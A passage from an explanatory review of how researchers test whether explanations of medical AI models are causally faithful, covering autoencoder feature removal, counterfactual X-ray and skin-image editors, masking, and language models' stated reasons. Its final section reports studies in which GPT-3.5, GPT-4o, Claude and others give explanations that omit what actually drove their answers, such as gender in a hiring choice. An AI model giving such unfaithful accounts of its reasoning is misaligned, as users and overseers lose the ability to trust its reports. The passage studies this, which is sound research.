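| CSFM | 11 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| ECG-JEPA | 15 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 10 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| ST-MEM | 10 | 1.68 | 0.74 |

Autoencoder features caused fewer side effects in all five models. But the best index was still 0.69, where 1 means that concepts from other families moved about as much as the target. Some of this spillover may be legitimate, since a faster heartbeat shortens other intervals. The test also covers only concepts that the edits could shift by a minimum amount, and no more than 15 of the 49 met that threshold in any model. A sixth model did not qualify.

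The readings in this test are estimates of concepts from the model's activations, not diagnoses. If an edit changes the reading for heart rate, then heart rate can be decoded from the activations in a way that responds to the edit, but a diagnostic model built on the same activations might not use it. The benchmark therefore shows how clean an edit is, which researchers studying diagnoses also need to know.

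### Random and size-matched controls

If removing a feature lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the loss of the named concept or just damage to the model. Researchers can separate the two by removing other features and comparing the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this unusually thoroughly in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, using five general-purpose language models that answered questions in mathematics, logic and science.

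They wanted to know whether the reasoning that a model writes out uses the same internal features as its direct answer. They ran each question with and without written reasoning and used the same autoencoder to find the features that were active in both. Then they subtracted these shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the answer, $\Delta p$. The controls were:

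- as many random features that were active in only one of the two runs;
- as many random features that were active only in the direct run;
- features active only in the direct run, chosen so that the subtracted vector had the same length;
- the shared features plus as many random ones from the direct run.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing random features barely changed it, even when the edit was the same size. Removing random features along with the shared ones made little further difference. The drop was therefore not due to the number of features removed or the size of the edit. Wang and colleagues also removed the same number of the most active features, shared or not, and the probability dropped slightly more than it did for the shared ones. Shared features therefore had no greater effect than strongly active ones, and many of the features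 may be both.

The same experiments give a measure of how little overlap predicts about effects. Wang and colleagues divided the cases at the median, both by how similar the features of the two runs were and by $\Delta p$. About half of all cases fall above the median for $\Delta p$ by definition. Among the cases with high similarity, the share was 0.54:

$$\frac{0.54}{0.50} = 1.08$$

High overlap thus raised the chance of a large causal effect by only 8%. The models were not medical, but medical researchers make the same inference when they find a clinical concept in a model's activations and conclude that the output depends on it.

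The medical studies have weaker controls. To show that CAST removes the right features, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefact features improved predictions, and blocking the mortality-related features harmed them. However, Gemini had classed 79% of this autoencoder's features as related to mortality, so the mortality-related features they blocked are close to a random sample of all its features. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the artefact features are dispensable, but it does not show that features with clinical labels matter more than others of the same size.

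*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did include a random-order comparison. Its features describe patterns in intensive-care records, such as shock that requires drugs to raise blood pressure. Four clinicians rated 30 feature labels for plausibility, with average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Setting features to zero in order of importance harmed the predictions more than doing so in random order.

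Removing features in random order is a useful baseline, but Yeo and colleagues train the component that selects important features partly by rewarding it when the prediction changes without them. Beating this baseline therefore mostly shows that the training worked. The comparison would be harder to pass if the random edits were matched in size, since the important features may be the most active ones.

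### Redundant features

A removal can also have no effect when the concept matters. Suppose an invented X-ray model holds effusion in two features, $a$ and $b$, and uses whichever is larger:

$$\text{log-odds} = 4\max(a, b) - 2$$

On a film with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, the probability is 0.88.

| Removed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| $a$ | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| $b$ | 2.0 | 0.88 |
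| Both | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The prediction depends entirely on effusion, but an investigator who removes one feature at a time will conclude that effusion hardly matters. Using slopes is also misleading, because on this film the output responds only to $a$, at a rate of 4. Mu and Chen's shortcut would therefore credit $a$ with 4 log-odds, although removing it lowers the output by only 0.4. They checked their shortcut and found that such large errors are not typical of their model, at least among the features they sampled.

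The remedy is to remove related features together, which requires knowing which features are related. Groups of features also seem to be more reproducible than single features. Duan and Qiu trained each autoencoder three times with different random seeds and paired the most similar features from different runs. On ECGs from MIMIC-IV, the pairs' average similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.38 across the six models, where 1 would be a perfect match. The spaces that the features spanned as a group overlapped much more, at 0.70 to 0.78. An effect found by removing one feature may therefore be hard to reproduce with a newly trained autoencoder, even if the model carries the same information.

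Removing a large group has its own cost, because it is more likely to take other concepts with it.

### Unnatural activations

Setting a concept's score to zero does not always represent the concept's absence. Suppose a model has a score $r$ for the width of the heart as a fraction of the width of the chest, and computes the log-odds of heart failure as $20(r - 0.5)$. A patient with $r = 0.6$ gets a probability of 0.88. Setting $r$ to 0 lowers the probability to almost 0, but a ratio of 0 would mean the patient had no heart. Setting $r$ to a healthy 0.45 lowers it to 0.27. The measured effect of the enlarged heart is 0.88 with $r = 0$ and 0.61 with $r = 0.45$. Only the second is medically meaningful, because it compares the enlarged heart with a healthy one.

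Features from sparse autoencoders are often inactive, so zero is a normal value for any one of them, but setting one to zero can still create an abnormal combination. If one removes the "collapsed lung" feature but leaves the features for the drain, the air under the skin and the shifted heart, the later layers may receive a pattern that no real X-ray produces. Their training did not include such patterns, so their response may have little to do with how they process real X-rays.

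Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, reject removal tests altogether for two reasons. First, setting a concept to a fixed value may not delete it completely, and may alter other concepts. Second, a model can behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. They cite earlier work on explanations of input features in which researchers exploited this second problem by changing how a model behaved on unnatural inputs, so that its explanations no longer revealed that it relied on features it should not have used.

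Realistic replacements reduce the problem. When Yeo and colleagues remove measurements from a patient's record, they prefer to substitute the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable rather than delete the entry. The equivalent inside a model would be to replace the feature's activation with its value for a similar patient without the finding, though the result is less realistic if the two patients are poorly matched.

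### Surrogates as an alternative

Instead of removing concepts, Kumar and Ahuja ask whether one can recover the model's output from the explanation. This requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the concepts and their stated importance back into a prediction. They argue that it should be as simple as the calculation a reader would do in their head, and use a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

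Here $p_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$. The explanation is faithful to the extent that $\hat{y}$ matches the model's real outputs for all classes.

Earlier studies had used more complicated surrogates. Kumar and Ahuja tested two of them with explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the model's own last layer, then randomised the importance values, and finally the concepts as well. One surrogate gave a perfect score even when the importance values were random, because it never used them. The other contained a small neural network with a million trainable parameters, which had evidently learned to make the prediction itself. In one version, this surrogate reproduced the model's top answer for 9% of images when the explanation was perfect and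 98% when it was completely random.

They used the simple surrogate to compare seven ways of discovering concepts in a model that classifies everyday objects. The error in the table is half the total difference between the true and the recovered probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Method | Same top answer as the model | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
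| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

ICE nearly always recovered the right answer, but its probabilities were far off. In medicine, that could mean naming the correct diagnosis while badly misstating how close the alternatives were. The sparse autoencoder did best but still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja gave each method only five concepts per class. Their test also applies only to a model's last layer, so the results provide little evidence about features from earlier layers, such as those in CAST.

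The test is a good check on explanations that replace the original model with a simpler one, like the logistic regression in CXR-LanIC, but it is not a substitute for intervention. The simpler model can match every output of the original even if its concepts are misnamed, and the explanation that scores perfectly on this test consists of raw weights without names.

### Wrong labels

Removing a feature tests whatever the feature responds to, which may differ from what its label describes. In Mu and Chen's main results, one of the features that most raises the model's predicted mortality is labeled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease and a very plausible reason to expect a death. A longer list in the appendix describes the same feature as the worsening of existing symptoms or the appearance of new ones, and the sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening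 pain and drainage. That reads like the standard advice at the end of a discharge note about when to call a doctor. The diagnosis codes attached to the feature include one for COPD and one for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease.

In the longer list, the feature that raises predicted mortality most on average responds to a "soft" abdomen in passages that record a normal examination. This feature is missing from the shorter list in the main text. Another feature that raises predicted mortality responds to descriptions of a patient improving. These features may be proxies for something else in the notes, such as how thoroughly the doctor wrote up the examination. If so, they are shortcuts that the artefact filter kept because the words that activate them are clinical.

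Controls for size would not catch a mislabelled feature, since it can still have a large and specific effect. Checking that the feature correlates with the concept in its label would not catch it either, because with thousands of directions to choose from, some will match almost any clinical term moderately well. For the six ECG models, Duan and Qiu took the best-matching autoencoder feature for each clinical measurement and found average correlations of 0.27 to 0.34. Using random directions instead gave 0.19 to 0.29.

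Researchers could test the "COPD exacerbation" feature on notes about COPD flare-ups with the standard advice deleted, and on notes about patients with healthy lungs that contain the advice. If the feature is active only in the notes with the advice, subtracting it measures how much the model relies on that standard text.

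## Editing the patient's image

A radiologist can look at an edited X-ray and confirm that the effusion is gone, but nobody can check a list of activations that way. As a result, a feature can be labeled "COPD exacerbation" when it responds to standard advice about when to call a doctor. An edited image also passes through the whole model, so if the model stores effusion in two places, the edit changes both.

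The change in the model's output measures the concept's causal effect only if the edit changes nothing else and the image stays realistic. If an editor erases a chest drain along with the collapsed lung, the measured effect of the collapsed lung will include any effect of the drain. If the editor leaves a smear where the edge of the lung was, the smear may affect the output. The two conditions can also conflict. For example, erasing only the edge of a collapsed lung leaves impossible anatomy.

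### How a generative editor works

One can edit by hand, as Storås and colleagues did when they pasted instruments into endoscopy images. Most recent work uses a generative model instead. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe one called RadCF. It works with four attributes of each film: the view (whether the beam entered from the front or the back), the patient's sex, the patient's age, and whether there is an effusion. An edit takes four steps:

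1. An encoder $E$ compresses the film $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. A network, given the film's true attributes $a$, converts the grid into what looks like random noise, $u$. The noise keeps whatever the attributes leave out, such as the shape of this patient's ribs.
3. The investigator changes one attribute, for instance from "effusion" to "no effusion", which gives $\tilde{a}$.
4. The network runs in the other direction, from the same noise but with the new attributes, and a decoder $D$ turns the result into a film.

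With $T$ for the network's path from noise to grid, this is

$$u = T^{-1}(E(x),\, a), \qquad \tilde{x} = D(T(u,\, \tilde{a}))$$

The edited film should show the same patient because it starts from the same noise.

No training film shows how the same patient would have looked at that moment without the effusion, so the network has to learn what an effusion looks like by comparing different patients. It can also learn other features that tend to differ between them. If films with effusions often show large hearts, and heart size is not among the four attributes, the network may also enlarge the heart when it adds an effusion. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there are no such hidden factors and that real data probably violate this assumption.

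They also have no true "after" picture to compare with, so they check the edits indirectly. Separately trained classifiers judge whether the effusion changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same. Reversing the edit should restore the original film, and the edited films as a group should resemble real ones. For effusion edits, RadCF and three other editors scored as follows (lower is better in the last two columns):

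| Editor | Effusion changed as intended | Sex unchanged | Error after reversing the edit | Distance from real films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The HVAE almost always changes the effusion, but it also seems to change the sex of about one patient in five. RadCF strikes the best balance, yet a third of its effusion edits fail according to the classifier. Failed edits make a diagnostic model look less dependent on effusion than it is, because they leave the effusion unchanged. Xing and colleagues also adapted RadCF to edit medical devices, the kind of edit needed for the invented drain model, and 73% of those edits succeeded.

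### Five skin-cancer classifiers

RadCF can only test the attributes on its list. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead let a generator change whatever moved a classifier's output, then asked dermatologists what had changed.

They examined five classifiers: DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model; ModelDerm, an academic model from 2018; Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. Each classifier had to tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary photographs.

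DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator $G$ for each classifier $f$ and each type of image, ten in all. $G$ takes an image $x$ and a target level $c$ from 0 (benign) to 9 (malignant), and its training rewards three things:

- The result looks real to a second network, the discriminator.
- The classifier's output lands near the target: $f(G(x, c)) \approx c/10 + 0.05$.
- Editing the result back to the original's own level restores the original: $G(G(x, c'), c) \approx x$, where $c$ is the level of $f(x)$.

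A low and a high target give a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original, so a tint that the generator adds to every image would not mislead them. DeGrave and colleagues chose the size of the edits partly by eye. They cut the weight on restoring the original from 100, the value in earlier work, to 3, because the differences were otherwise too faint to see.

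DeGrave and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the earlier technique. Its discriminator compared each edited image with real images that had received a similar output from the classifier. This encourages the generator to add any feature that accompanies that output, including features the classifier doesn't use. The new discriminator compares edited images with all real images. To test this change, they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The classifier had been trained on images without dots, so it was unlikely to rely on them. The generator trained with the old discriminator still edited the dot, but the one trained with the new discriminator did not.

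Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, rejected images with visible artefacts. They then reviewed pairs made from 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, for all five classifiers. They worked independently and saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version was "malignant". For each pair they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and what differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and after that they could also choose from a list compiled from those descriptions.

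| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma in all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Some classifiers, mainly SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Debatable: a sign of age or sun exposure, but in no guideline |
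| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images | No, though it hints at the part of the body |
| Pinker image | Direction depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in photographs | No |

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the photographs. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone, or to dim lighting and camera settings. The edits do not separate these possibilities because the generator can conflate skin tone with lighting and camera settings.

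DeGrave and colleagues checked the pinkness result without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and running the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm. This is the strongest evidence in the study because only the colour changed.

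No existing tool reliably adds or removes a pigment network while leaving the rest of the lesion alone, so the same check was not possible for pigment networks. The evidence is therefore weaker for the attributes dermatologists care about most. A pair of images can also differ in several ways at once. The table shows how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, which is not an effect size. An attribute may come up often because many lesions have it or because it is easy to see. The dermatologists also can't report a cue they have no words for.

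In a side result relevant to plausibility, Scanoma best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, separated the attributes before showing them to anyone. They first trained a classifier and continued only if it performed well. Next they trained StylEx, an image generator, to reproduce both an image's appearance and the classifier's response to it. StylEx generates images from a list of coordinates, each of which tends to control one visual property. The researchers then moved each coordinate up and down on many images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15.

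The search discards coordinates that change the output in opposite directions on different images. This keeps the results tidy, but it would also hide a finding that raises the predicted risk in some patients and lowers it in others.

In the last step, a panel looked at pictures with one attribute turned up or down. It included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in the type of image (an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist). The clinicians proposed what each attribute was, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might find it useful. Across eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, retinal images and chest X-rays, they found some reassuring attributes and some odd ones:

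- The cataract classifier responded to the spokes that a cataract forms in the lens, as an ophthalmologist would.
- Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, and the same attribute went with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female.
- The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal (the paper is inconsistent about the direction). Portable machines, which hospitals use for sicker patients, vary more in exposure.
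- A thicker arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that comes with age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled diabetes, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suspected the dataset. It came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy.

A purely technical or purely medical team would have had trouble interpreting the eyeliner result. A heatmap would have marked the edge of the eyelid, where an ophthalmologist might well expect signs of disease.

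Lang and colleagues warn that their method "was not designed to assess causality", meaning the causes of disease in patients. The eyeliner edit shows an effect on the classifier's output, but it does not identify a cause of anaemia. The names of the attributes also remain the panel's hypotheses. Lang and colleagues do not recommend the method for explaining a single patient's result in the clinic.

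### Adding one named finding

More recent editors often start from a clinical finding. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing models to add a finding to a chest X-ray from a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 edited films without seeing the instructions. They considered 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. For six of the eight findings, they saw the requested finding in 89–99% of films. Emphysema and nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them.

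The readers saw no real films for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues list as a limitation. This makes the 93% hard to interpret, just as an approval rate is hard to interpret without decoys.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays whose reports mentioned no abnormality, added one finding at a time, and ran four published models on the edited images. The models also raised their predictions for findings that the researchers had not added. ElixrB, a general-purpose X-ray model, raised its predictions for pneumonia and edema by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another general-purpose model, changed its predictions least, but adding a lung mass still raised them for every finding, by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one finding as a shortcut for another.

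The readers' notes weaken this conclusion. They saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films to which RoentMod had added edema, and in 35–50% of the films for each of the other added findings. When an added effusion raises a model's prediction for an enlarged heart, the model may therefore be right. Changes in the prediction for hernia after adding edema are harder to defend, because unrelated findings seldom appeared. But the enlarged heart, rather than the edema, could have caused even these changes.

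The unedited films may also contain abnormalities that their reports don't mention. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), which describes an editor for inserting or removing a single finding, notes that a finding missing from a report has not been confirmed absent.

In a test with a known answer, Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between effusion and the view, then used RadCF to change the view of each film. The edit changed 11% of the predictions when the data had no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The classifiers' area under the curve on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would have missed their reliance on the view.

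A classifier with no reason to use the view should not react when the view changes, so the 11% needs an explanation. The editor is one likely cause, because it probably alters the effusion in some films when it changes the view. After these edits, the separate effusion classifier agreed with the original record on only 73% of films. A result of 11% on an unknown model would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model uses the view.

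Small findings are particularly hard to edit. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) edited chest X-rays by shifting their representations in an autoencoder along concept activation vectors. They measured how well the changed pixels overlapped with boxes drawn around the finding, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). With averaged vectors from one large dataset, the score was 0.36 for an enlarged heart, 0.05 for effusion, 0.04 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 0.0004 for nodules. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder cannot reproduce fine detail, and that one vector cannot represent a nodule that may be anywhere in the lung. If a diagnostic model's output stayed the same after such an edit, the reason could be that the edit had not changed the nodule.

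### Clinicians' objections to unrealistic edits

An edit can also be wrong even if it uses only real tissue. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) explains a classifier that predicts high blood pressure from MRI scans of the heart. Software outlines the left ventricle's cavity and muscular wall, and the right ventricle's cavity. MiMICRI then replaces one or more of these parts in one patient's scan with the same parts from another patient with the opposite prediction, aligning their centres.

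Guo and colleagues took 100 scans, of which the classifier had labelled 21 as high blood pressure and 79 as normal. They swapped every possible combination of the three parts in both directions:

$$21 \times 79 \times 2 \times 7 = 23{,}226 \text{ edited scans}$$

Replacing more parts changed more predictions. Replacing only the wall of the left ventricle changed none, although a thickened wall is one of the first things a cardiologist looks for in severe high blood pressure.

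A paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist who works on heart imaging reviewed the tool. The cardiologist objected that the wall and the cavity cannot vary separately, because one encloses the other. A thick wall from one patient does not fit around the cavity of another. The zero could therefore mean either that the classifier does not use the wall, or that the edited scans never showed a properly thickened one. He also suggested that the classifier might rely on abdominal fat, in which case changing the heart in the image would not affect its output.

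Guo and colleagues had already checked realism by running the segmentation software on a sample of the edited scans, and it found the parts easily. The cardiologist still saw errors in some of them because he was judging whether the parts belonged together, while the software only needed to recognise each part. To make the scans plausible, the editor would have to adjust the tissue around the wall, and then a change in the prediction would no longer be due to the wall alone.

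The cardiologist suggested making swaps that make more physiological sense, such as combining a small left ventricle with a dilated right one, and taking the replacement parts from patients with similar characteristics. Both suggestions restrict the choice of edits so that the resulting scans could exist.

### Masking

The simplest edit is to cover part of the image, which needs no generative model. Researchers often test heatmaps this way. They cover patches in order, starting with the one the heatmap ranks highest, and record the model's confidence at each step. If the heatmap is good, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The same test applies to a concept if someone can outline it in the image.

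What one covers the patches with matters a great deal. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four options on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. This table shows the area under the confidence curve for Grad-CAM heatmaps and for a random ranking of patches:

| Patches replaced by | Grad-CAM | Random ranking | Difference |
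|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.323 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM looks no better than chance with black patches but clearly better than chance with attention masking. The classifier and the heatmaps are the same in both cases.

The cause is the brightness scale. Poolpol and colleagues had standardised the scans, so 0 is average brightness and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They set "black" to −10 and "white" to 10, and no pixel in the test scans was that extreme. An invented model with two inputs shows what this can do. Let $l$ be the brightness of a lesion and $b$ that of the background, with

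$$\text{log-odds of cancer} = l + 0.3\,b$$

A scan with $l = 2$ and $b = 0$ gets a probability of 0.88. Replacing the lesion with average tissue ($l = 0$) lowers this to 0.50, and doing the same to the background changes nothing. Painting the background black ($b = -10$) lowers it to 0.27. This is a larger drop than replacing the lesion with average tissue causes, because even a small weight has a large effect when its input is far outside the normal range.

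The breast MRI results fit this account. Black patches sharply reduced the classifier's confidence wherever they were placed. Switching from attention masking to black patches hardly changed the score for Grad-CAM, but it lowered the score for randomly chosen patches from 0.512 to 0.355.

Attention masking avoids the problem by leaving the patches out of the computation. The classifier is a transformer, which uses weights to combine information from different patches, and masking prevents the remaining patches from using the removed ones. It works only for transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing is still unlike anything in ordinary training data. For other models, filling the patches with the scan's darkest value seems a reasonable substitute, since it separated the two rankings almost as well.

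Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, used masking to test concepts on 40 retinal photographs. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations, and recorded how strongly two systems still reported lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve enters the eye). One system, MedSAM, outlines structures. The other, Qwen2.5-VL, is a vision-language model that answers questions about the image. Faithfulness here is the correlation between how much of a concept the mask affected and how much the system's response changed. The ranges cover four datasets:

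| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither system is more faithful overall. MedSAM's reports followed the evidence better for lesions, and Qwen's did for vessels. An average over the concepts would have hidden this difference, so it makes sense to test each concept separately. Only three of MedSAM's 12 correlations and all four of Qwen's for vessels were statistically significant.

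The high scores for vessels may be partly an artefact. Vessels run across most of the retina, so covering more of the photograph nearly always covers more vessel. A system that grew less confident each time a region was blacked out would score well without recognising vessels. Mollapour and colleagues note that regions this large also tend to contain several concepts. The study measures only whether a system's report of a concept depends on the image, so it does not show whether any diagnosis depends on the concept.

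### When an edit changes several findings

RoentMod's enlarged hearts show how easily an edit can change more than it should. There are two main ways to measure these unintended changes. Clinicians can list every finding they see in the edited films without knowing which one the editor was supposed to add, as Cooke and colleagues' readers did. Alternatively, separately trained classifiers can score attributes other than the target before and after the edit. Using classifiers is cheaper and covers every film, but only for the attributes someone thought to include. RadCF's effusion edits left view, sex and age almost unchanged, but Xing and colleagues did not score heart size this way.

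Some extra changes are legitimate, depending on the question. Patients with large effusions often cannot stand, so hospitals image them lying down, which changes the view. Xing and colleagues can let the view change with the effusion or hold it fixed. One would let it change to picture the patient without the disease, but has to hold it fixed to test whether a model responds to the effusion itself. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares editors that use a diagram of which attributes influence which with editors that use only information about which attributes are related. When the edit changed an effect, the editors with the causal diagram disturbed its causes less. For example, changing a finding that becomes more common with age should not make the patient look older. This advantage depends on the diagram being correct.

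Once the extra changes are on record, one can take them into account. Suppose that adding an effusion raises a model's predicted risk by 0.30 on average, and that an enlarged heart appears in 40% of the edited films. If the rise is 0.60 in those films and 0.10 in the others, then

$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

The effect of the effusion alone is closer to 0.10 than to 0.30, provided that the two groups of films were similar before the edit. (These numbers are invented.)

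The calculation needs enough clean edits, but RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 92% of the films to which it added edema, leaving only 8 in 100. One could instead add an enlarged heart alone, measure its effect, and subtract that from the combined effect, assuming the two effects are additive. RoentMod also produced edema in 46% of the films to which it added an enlarged heart, so only the other 54% could be used to measure that effect.

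## Testing the reasons a language model gives

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray. A researcher can remove a symptom from a written case by deleting the words that mention it, whereas removing a finding from an X-ray requires filling in the anatomy behind it. Language models also give their reasons in words, so the researcher can see which concepts to test. The researcher lists the concepts in a case, changes or deletes one, asks the question again, and checks whether the concepts that change the answer are the ones the model gave as reasons.

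Matton and colleagues give a non-medical example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. After they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

### Comparing effects with explanations

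For medical cases, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each case, sort them into categories such as symptoms and clinical tests, and write versions with one concept deleted. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. The answers and explanations yield each concept's causal effect (CE) and explanation-implied effect (EE), as defined earlier. Faithfulness for a question $x$ with concepts $C$ is the Pearson correlation between the two:

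$$F(x) = \text{PCC}\big(CE(x, C),\ EE(x, C)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts exactly in line with their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of an effect, and a correlation across the few concepts in one case is even rougher. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which pools information across cases in two stages. One stage estimates how each deletion shifts the probabilities of the answers, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If deleting a laboratory test usually has a modest effect, the model pulls a very large estimate for one test towards the modest range unless the 50 answers strongly support it. The other stage estimates the correlations for all the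 questions together, assuming they vary around a shared average. This pooling may make a concept with an unusual effect look more typical than it is.

They tested 30 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions:

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

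The explanations give some information about what influenced the models' answers, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. Clinical tests tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations nearly always cited some tests and rarely cited others.

In the case of the cheerleader who collapsed, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32. Claude never mentioned it in its explanations, and the vital signs it always cited had an effect of only 0.07. When a model has two answers to choose from, a drop from 90% to 60% in how often it chooses one of them corresponds to an effect of about 0.31, and a drop from 90% to 77% corresponds to about 0.07. The sentence that describes her as alert and oriented also contains the best clue to her diagnosis, that she is anorexic, so an edit that removed the whole sentence would also have removed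 that clue.

For GPT-4o, mental status had one of the largest effects in the same case, but that effect was only 0.04. A correlation does not show how small the effects are, because it depends on how much each concept matters relative to the others.

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to 20 MedQA questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini was 92% accurate and scored 0.17 for faithfulness, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 44% accurate and scored 0.29. The intervals for both faithfulness scores include zero, so the less accurate model's higher score may be due to chance. The prompt also seemed to affect faithfulness. When the models answered before explaining, Llama's score rose to 0.42 and GPT-4.1-mini's fell to 0.06.

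### Removing the cited reasons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi use a simpler test. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models: GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax M2.5, and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Each model answered and named the key concepts behind its answer (five in the standard procedure). The team then removed the mention of one concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed.

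Of the cited concepts, 23.3% passed, although the paper's tables imply 25%. The pass rate was 21.2% when the model's answer was correct and 39.8% when it was incorrect. Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart, whose mother took lithium and had an alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. These are the five concepts it cited:

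| Cited concept | In the case as printed? | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes | Same | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes | Changed | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Same | Unused |
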